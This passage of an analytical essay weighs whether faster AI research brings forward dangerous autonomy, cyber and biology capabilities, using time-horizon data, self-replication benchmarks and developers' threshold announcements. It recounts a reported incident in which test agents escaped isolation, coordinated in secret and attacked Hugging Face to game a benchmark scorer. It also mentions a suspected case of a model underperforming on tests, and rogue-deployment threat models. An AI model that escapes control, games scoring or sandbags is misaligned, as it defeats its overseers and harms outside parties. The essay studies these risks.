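Shorter times between rounds of experiments would be one of the clearest signs that the gap was closing. Rounds took about a month at Ginkgo, and cutting that to two or three days in similar projects would remove most of the avoidable delay. Other important signs would be a laboratory running for months without anyone repairing it, or simulations making correct predictions about kinds of cells that were missing from their training data. The number of experiments a laboratory can run is a much poorer guide. Recursion, a drug company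 in Salt Lake City, can already run up to 2.2 million a week, but its cells grow no faster than those in other laboratories.

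## Does autonomy depend on the same skills as AI research?

Autonomy is the ability to pursue a long task without human direction, including getting the resources the task requires. The laboratory delays that slow progress in biology hardly affect it, because autonomous agents, like agents that do AI research, work almost entirely through computers. An agent that could run a research project for several days without help would already have much of the skill needed to act unsupervised for other purposes.

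Besides skill, the agent needs an opportunity, meaning access to systems, money, computing power and enough time before somebody intervenes. Unless a person tells it to do the harmful thing, it also needs a disposition to act beyond its instructions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses a similar division into means, motive and opportunity to assess the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make it very robust, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

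The agent needs all of these together, so speeding up one may not bring the danger any closer. Suppose agents are 12 months from having the skill to sustain themselves and 24 months from having lasting access to money and computing power. If faster AI research halves only the wait for the skill, agents will have it in 6 months, but the danger will still be 24 months away.

### The skills that overlap

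An AI agent trying to keep itself running would need much the same skills as a research engineer. The engineer prepares data, writes code, starts a training run, watches it for hours, works out why it crashed and restarts it. The agent would have to write software, manage machines, notice failures and keep track of its goal over thousands of actions.

Recovering from mistakes is probably the most important of these shared skills. Suppose a project takes 500 steps and an agent makes a serious mistake on 1% of them. The agent will finish less than 1% of its projects if every mistake ends the project (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007), but about 78% if it catches and repairs 95% of its mistakes (0.9995^500 ≈ 0.78). Developers who want agents to run long experiments have to teach them to recover from mistakes, and an agent that had learned this could use it elsewhere. The Kimi model that trained only on coding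 tasks also got better at finishing other long projects.

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of this kind of skill. The first five figures below come from estimates METR published in January 2026, and METR added the last in May.

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
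| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

In METR's January figures, horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These values are slightly out of date because METR corrected a mistake in its method in March. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those, relying on estimates for the rest.

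Outside analysts are more confident in the trend than in the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

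Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem: tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through the easier range around 2024, so some of the fast growth in time horizons since then may reflect the choice of tasks.

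A horizon of 16 hours measures how long the tasks take humans, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster. The model's even chance of success is also an average across tasks of that length. On tasks that take humans one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent acting alone can't get past the tasks it always fails by retrying them.

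### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program scoring it. None of METR's tasks require repeated exchanges with a person, although most human projects lasting months depend on collaboration.

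The choice of subjects probably also makes the models look more capable than they are. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the longer tasks are cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning work, which developers train their models to do. This supports the view that one kind of training improves research, cyber and autonomous skills together. It also means that the horizons may be a poor measure of how well an agent can deal with a landlord, a bank or a suspicious colleague.

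OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula relating task length to success can turn these rates into rough horizons. With METR's average slope of 0.6, and typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, both pairs of success rates imply a 50% horizon of about 40 minutes in March and about two and a half hours in October. The October horizon of OpenAI's agents was less than a sixth of the one METR reported in May for another company's older model. But their horizon doubled roughly every four months, about as fast as horizons on test tasks do.

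Part of the difference in level comes from how each organisation measures human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than employees who know it well. Even so, the comparison suggests that messy work lowers agents' performance by a large factor without necessarily slowing their improvement. At one doubling every four months, a sixfold gap is a delay of about ten months.

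In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam interprets similar data more pessimistically. He argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's trend implied. The two interpretations use different success rates and different months, so both could be right. Naam's 80% standard is probably more relevant to autonomy, since an agent that fails at half of what it tries won't last long without human help.

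### Which would arrive first?

METR updated its measurements on November 20 with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, models were still improving exponentially at tasks that a program can check, but were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

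Weak judgement is a bigger obstacle to fully automated research than to unsupervised action. To replace a research team, AI systems would have to choose which questions are worth years of work and recognise a promising result before anyone can confirm it. An agent that only had to keep running and carry out a familiar kind of cyberattack would need some judgement about people and unfamiliar situations, but little of this scientific judgement. AI systems could therefore become skilled enough for dangerous autonomy before they can fully automate research, or at about the same time.

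The accelerated share *s* for autonomous skill is probably close to 1, because nearly all the work toward it happens on computers. But if models acquire the skill before AI research speeds up much, automated research could bring autonomy only a little closer, because little of that work would remain to speed up.

Research has already sped up without fully autonomous researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent speedup to AI use. METR was very unsure of that figure, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. METR also thought the speedup itself could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers and contributing little on its own. Partial automation could therefore still bring autonomous skill forward by some months, even if full automation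 came too late to matter.

The overlap also varies across research tasks. An agent that can reliably monitor a machine might still be unable to set one up. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models for users.

### Money, machines and people who notice

AISI's benchmark RepliBench tests some of the abilities an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. It covers obtaining a model's weights, getting computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of its 20 evaluations. AISI reports that two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. There seem to be no later published figures, so the results come from models well over a year old.

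AISI nevertheless judged that those models were unlikely to copy themselves in the real world. They did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. Outside a test, an agent would have to complete all the stages in order before anyone noticed and stopped it.

The tests used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. Real services check customers' identities, banks block unusual payments, and providers can close an account after a complaint. AISI therefore treats failure as fairly good evidence that a model can't replicate itself, but doesn't treat success on every part as proof that it can.

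Faster AI research would weaken some of these obstacles. A more capable agent could earn money more easily or run on fewer machines. But banks mostly determine how strictly they check customers and how quickly their staff react to unusual activity, and companies can tighten these checks while AI improves. Faster AI research should therefore speed up gains in skill more than gains in opportunity for an agent operating outside the company that made it.

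People are also choosing to give agents more access. AISI examined more than 1,000 finance-focused connections that let AI systems use outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new connections increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data. The data came from public listings, so it doesn't show how many businesses used the connections or how much money moved through them.

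When an AI company automates its research, it gives agents computing power, code and permission to act. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. These agents don't have to earn money or pass identity checks, because the company has already paid for the machines.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an incident involving OpenAI's agents showed how these parts combine. OpenAI investigated and found that models it was testing had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an outside account.

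OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. Many had tasks that flaws in the benchmark made impossible, and they began looking for other ways to get a passing score. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scoring worked.

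Without being asked to organise themselves, the agents kept a shared project going for days, divided the work and passed on what they learned. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments made while it was active, and others divided their assignments further. To get results that would help the group, some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances. METR found that together the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. These skills are close to those a research organisation needs.

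The agents' judgement was much less impressive. Early on, they worked out how to produce the answers they needed but assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist. This fits the weakness METR later measured on open-ended tasks.

The incident provides little evidence about whether agents could survive outside a company. OpenAI supplied the computing power and ran the agents side by side on shared systems, and activity fell as their runs ended. The agents didn't have to support themselves or start again somewhere else. METR's account is also limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it.

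### Why disposition need not follow skill

Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, but the forum version of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes one that considered the activity malicious and refused to take part. Agents with similar skills and the same opportunity can evidently make different choices.

An agent's disposition to overstep its instructions also doesn't naturally rise with its skill. A chess program can beat every human player without doing anything except choose moves. Developers want agents to be more skilful, but they don't want them to exceed their instructions, and they can train against it. In an OpenAI test, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol often did. Another test might rank the two models differently, but this one shows that a more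 skilful model isn't always more inclined to overstep.

Some ways of improving skill could still make the problem worse. Rewarding a model whenever it passes an automatic check encourages it to keep trying, which is useful in a long experiment. But if the task is impossible, the same persistence may lead the model to attack whatever stands in its way. OpenAI described one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, an internal one, as highly persistent. Such training is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators would need to reproduce the behaviour, search the training data for similar cases and, ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see what changed.

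Faster AI research could therefore improve or worsen agents' disposition. It might produce more persistent agents before anyone understood how to restrain them, or it might help researchers find better training methods sooner. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, and grew faster after the incident. The accelerated share *s* is not useful for describing disposition, because disobedience is not a milestone that developers are working toward.

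A system may be dangerous even if it isn't disposed to replicate on its own initiative. OpenAI's description of autonomous replication also covers a model that acts on explicit instructions, so a malicious person could tell it to replicate.

The number of agents also matters. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would seriously exceed its instructions, and each acts independently. A company running 20,000 agents would expect two such cases and have about an 86% chance of at least one. If better training halved the tendency while automated research increased the number of agents tenfold, the company would expect ten cases. In practice the agents may not be independent, since in July a single agent set up the main message board that hundreds of others then used.

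## What does the order in which thresholds were crossed show?

Since 2025, developers have announced which danger thresholds their models have reached or come close to. The dates of these announcements are a rough check on whether models approach every threshold at the same speed, because a company may announce its judgement well before or after a model gains the ability.

The table lists the main announcements up to early December 2026. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the set of stricter protections that Anthropic's policy required at the time for models that passed certain thresholds. The Google entries are warning levels, not thresholds.

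| Date | Developer | Announcement | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic | Applies ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 | Precaution, because it could not rule out significant help with known weapons |
| June 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches the warning level for cyber | Test results |
| July 17, 2025 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm |
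| August 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reaches the warning level for CBRN | Technical knowledge in some scenarios |
| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber | Precaution |
| February 10, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 does not reach the AI research threshold then in force | Partly subjective assessments |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical in cyber | Working attacks on hardened software |
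| September 22, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1, but not CB-2 or the AI research threshold | Tests and expert judgement |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Declares its AI research threshold met | Expected progress |
| November 17, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cyber, High in biology and High in self-improvement | Internal and outside tests |

OpenAI's models reached the High threshold in biology just under seven months before they reached it in cyber. They reached Critical in cyber about seven months after that, but have stayed at High in biology. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms the High biology rating for both models that OpenAI launched on November 17. By then, 16 months had passed since the first High rating in biology, more than twice as long as cyber took to go from High to Critical.

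Anthropic's record in biology looks similar. Sixteen months after it introduced the ASL-3 protections, its newest model still fell short of CB-2, although Anthropic had revised that threshold in the meantime. Anthropic has no cyber threshold for comparison. Google's warnings came in the opposite order, with cyber about two months ahead of CBRN, so biology doesn't come first for all AI models.

The end of the cyber interval is a little uncertain too, because OpenAI based its September rating on only a few hardened systems. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, as Critical. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used this model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. If the September evidence is considered too thin and the interval ends in November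 instead, cyber took about nine months, still far less than 16.

### Progress on the same tests

Cyber capability may have grown faster. The crossing dates can't establish this, because the time between two levels depends on how far apart they are as well as how fast models improve. Successive models' scores on the same tests are better evidence.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart. One of OpenAI's internal tests uses recent flaws in the Chrome browser and in V8, the part of Chrome that runs website code. A model succeeds if it makes the target computer run instructions the model chose. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that success rose from 31.5% of attempts to 53.5% between the two releases.

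Biology scores changed little between the same two models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found a gain of about three percentage points on the Virology Capabilities Test, to roughly 61%, and a modest gain on a test about human pathogens. The new model did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. Its score for evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders fell from 72.8% to 69.8%.

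However, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports mixed results from two other testers. Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in cyber, while Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology. The flaws in OpenAI's browser test also became public between June and August, so GPT-6.2 Astra may have seen some of the answers in training.

The biology scores might also be too low because of how the model behaved during testing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi suspects that it performed below its ability on the biology tests. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, it explains some of the apparent difference in progress.

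There is some direct evidence that cyber capability grew faster in late 2026. It covers one pair of models and less than three months, so it can't explain why biology had already been at High for more than a year.

### The distance between the levels

The two levels may also be further apart in biology than in cyber. The higher level in cyber mainly involves better-protected targets, while in biology the task changes from helping a novice make a known threat to helping an expert develop a new one, or to doing the physical work without people.

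AISI estimates that cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would have grown a little less than threefold while cyber went from High to Critical. If biological ability had grown just as fast, it would have increased more than tenfold in 16 months. Biology's High and Critical levels would therefore have to be more than ten times apart on this scale for Critical to remain out of reach. A gap that large is not absurd, given how different the two tasks are, but no comparable scale exists for biology, so nobody can check whether it exists.

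The test results provide some support for a wide gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly three times as high as experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. But when OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to see whether a version without safeguards would produce dangerous new ideas, they found that it struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel threats (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). A model can evidently know far more than most experts and still lack an ability that the Critical level may require.

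The scientists used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge who was looking for ideas. An expert who already had a promising idea might get much more from the model, and OpenAI's Critical level concerns that kind of user. The results therefore suggest that the model rarely comes up with new threats itself, but they are weaker evidence that it couldn't help an expert develop one.

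Software-based biology looks much easier for the model. SecureBio asked AI agents to reproduce published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards achieved 77.9% to 106.6% of the published tools' performance. If better tools were enough to help an expert develop a new threat, the gap between High and Critical could close faster than the pandemic scientists' verdict suggests.

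### Precaution and measurement

OpenAI may also have classified biology as High before its models reached that level. In June 2025, the company expected its next models to reach it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* also noted that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one. When ChatGPT agent came out the next month, OpenAI applied the High safeguards without waiting for proof that the model had reached the threshold.

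Biology's 16 months at High would shrink to the seven that cyber took only if the July 2025 rating was nine months early and the real crossing came in April 2026. This is plausible, since Anthropic was still unsure that month whether Claude Mythos Preview had passed CB-1, a broadly similar threshold. The mid-2025 laboratory trial also found no clear benefit for novices.

But OpenAI also rated cyber High as a precaution. If that rating was three months early, cyber took about four months to go from High to Critical, and the biology rating would have to have been a year early to match. Each month that passes without a Critical finding in biology adds another month to how early the biology rating would have to have been.

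A Critical finding could take longer when a capability is harder to measure. In cyber, OpenAI took only 25 days to go from its August 7 warning about Astra to a Critical rating, partly because it could give the model real software to attack. In one test, OpenAI saw Astra break out of a browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. The equivalent test in biology would mean letting a model help create a dangerous new pathogen, which nobody could responsibly do.

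Developers have to use substitutes. Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could complete alone. The project, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory, required the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. In a passage Turner quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result, so even an excellent score would not automatically lead to a Critical rating.

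New biological tests are also slow to build. Bio-Probe is an experimental test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for it, and someone had to run each experiment before OpenAI could turn it into a question.

OpenAI is starting to prepare for a Critical biology finding and is working through four scenarios to decide what safeguards it would need. thezvi doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is not confident about this. A company that can't measure an ability well may declare the lower level early, to be safe, and the higher one late, because it has no decisive evidence. Either would lengthen the time between the two declarations, even if biological ability had grown as fast as cyber ability. Together with a wider gap between the levels, these effects could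 explain the whole difference.

### Why the dates don't measure acceleration

Even if cyber did grow faster, speeding up AI research might still bring both fields' thresholds closer by the same factor. The argument about equal rates concerns how much each field would speed up, and the dates when thresholds were crossed reflect only how fast each field moved.

Much of the record also comes from before automated research had a large measured effect. At OpenAI, cyber reached Critical in September, and the company released its first model rated High in self-improvement in November. Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration from AI that September, and the dates can't be used to separate any smaller effect from the effects of extra chips and staff.

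Companies' release decisions also affect the dates. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model with High self-improvement that OpenAI has released to the public, but an internal model may have reached that level earlier.

OpenAI is rewriting its framework because models are now reaching levels that were hypothetical when it wrote most of the document in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. If the new version moves the Critical level for biology, the date of a Critical finding in biology won't be comparable with the date of one in cyber.

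### Fixed tasks, before and after

A better test would compare growth on the same tasks before and after AI research sped up. It could work like this:

1. Testers choose cyber, biology and autonomy tasks now, including many that no current model can do, and keep the answers private.
2. They give old and new models the same tools, computing budget and number of attempts, with safeguards turned off.
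3. They establish when AI research sped up, using evidence other than the scores on these tasks.
4. For each field, they divide the growth rate after that date by the growth rate before it.

If acceleration is equal, the result of the last step will be the same in every field, even if the fields grow at very different speeds. The invented example below assumes that AI research became twice as fast and that testers can measure ability in both fields by the length of task a model can complete:

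| | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 5 months | 2.5 months | 2 |
| Biology, if acceleration is equal | 10 months | 5 months | 2 |
| Biology, if acceleration is unequal | 10 months | 8 months | 1.25 |

The result would also give an estimate of the accelerated share *s*. With twofold acceleration, a speedup of 2 means *s* is 1, and a speedup of 1.25 means *s* is 0.4, because 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 1.25.

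Establishing when research sped up may be the hardest step. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes perplexity, measured on text instead of DNA, as part of a shared standard for AI progress. OpenAI has published its own perplexity results over time. If perplexity suddenly began to fall faster, testers could date the change without cyber or biology scores. But extra computing power also lowers perplexity, so companies would have to disclose how much they had used. A company's progress can also speed up because it is catching up with a rival, which thezvi thinks may explain some of the recent change in Anthropic's trend.

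Existing biology scores show why the tasks and conditions have to stay fixed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Mythos Preview scored almost 14 points more in April 2026 than the best model had a year earlier, but GPT-6.2 Astra added only about 4 more by November. Progress on this test seems to have slowed as AI research was speeding up. But different organisations reported these scores, possibly under different conditions. SecureBio also leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, which can change the score if those questions were unusually hard or easy. It has since written a second version of the test that is harder to pass through shortcuts, though GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both.

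Six months after research sped up, biological task lengths in the example would have grown by 1.2 doublings if acceleration was equal and 0.75 if it was not. That difference is less than half a doubling, while METR's confidence interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, spans about two. Testing many models on the same tasks would reduce the error, but testers might still need up to two years to tell the two cases apart, when the difference would be 1.8 doublings.

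Digital tasks would also leave out the laboratory. Researchers could repeat a small trial every six months with new participants, the same harmless procedures and the best models available at the time. The success rate of a group using only the internet would show whether participants or teaching videos had improved. Such trials would measure growth in what people can do with a model's help. This growth matters most for the biological thresholds, and the announcements so far contain little information about it.
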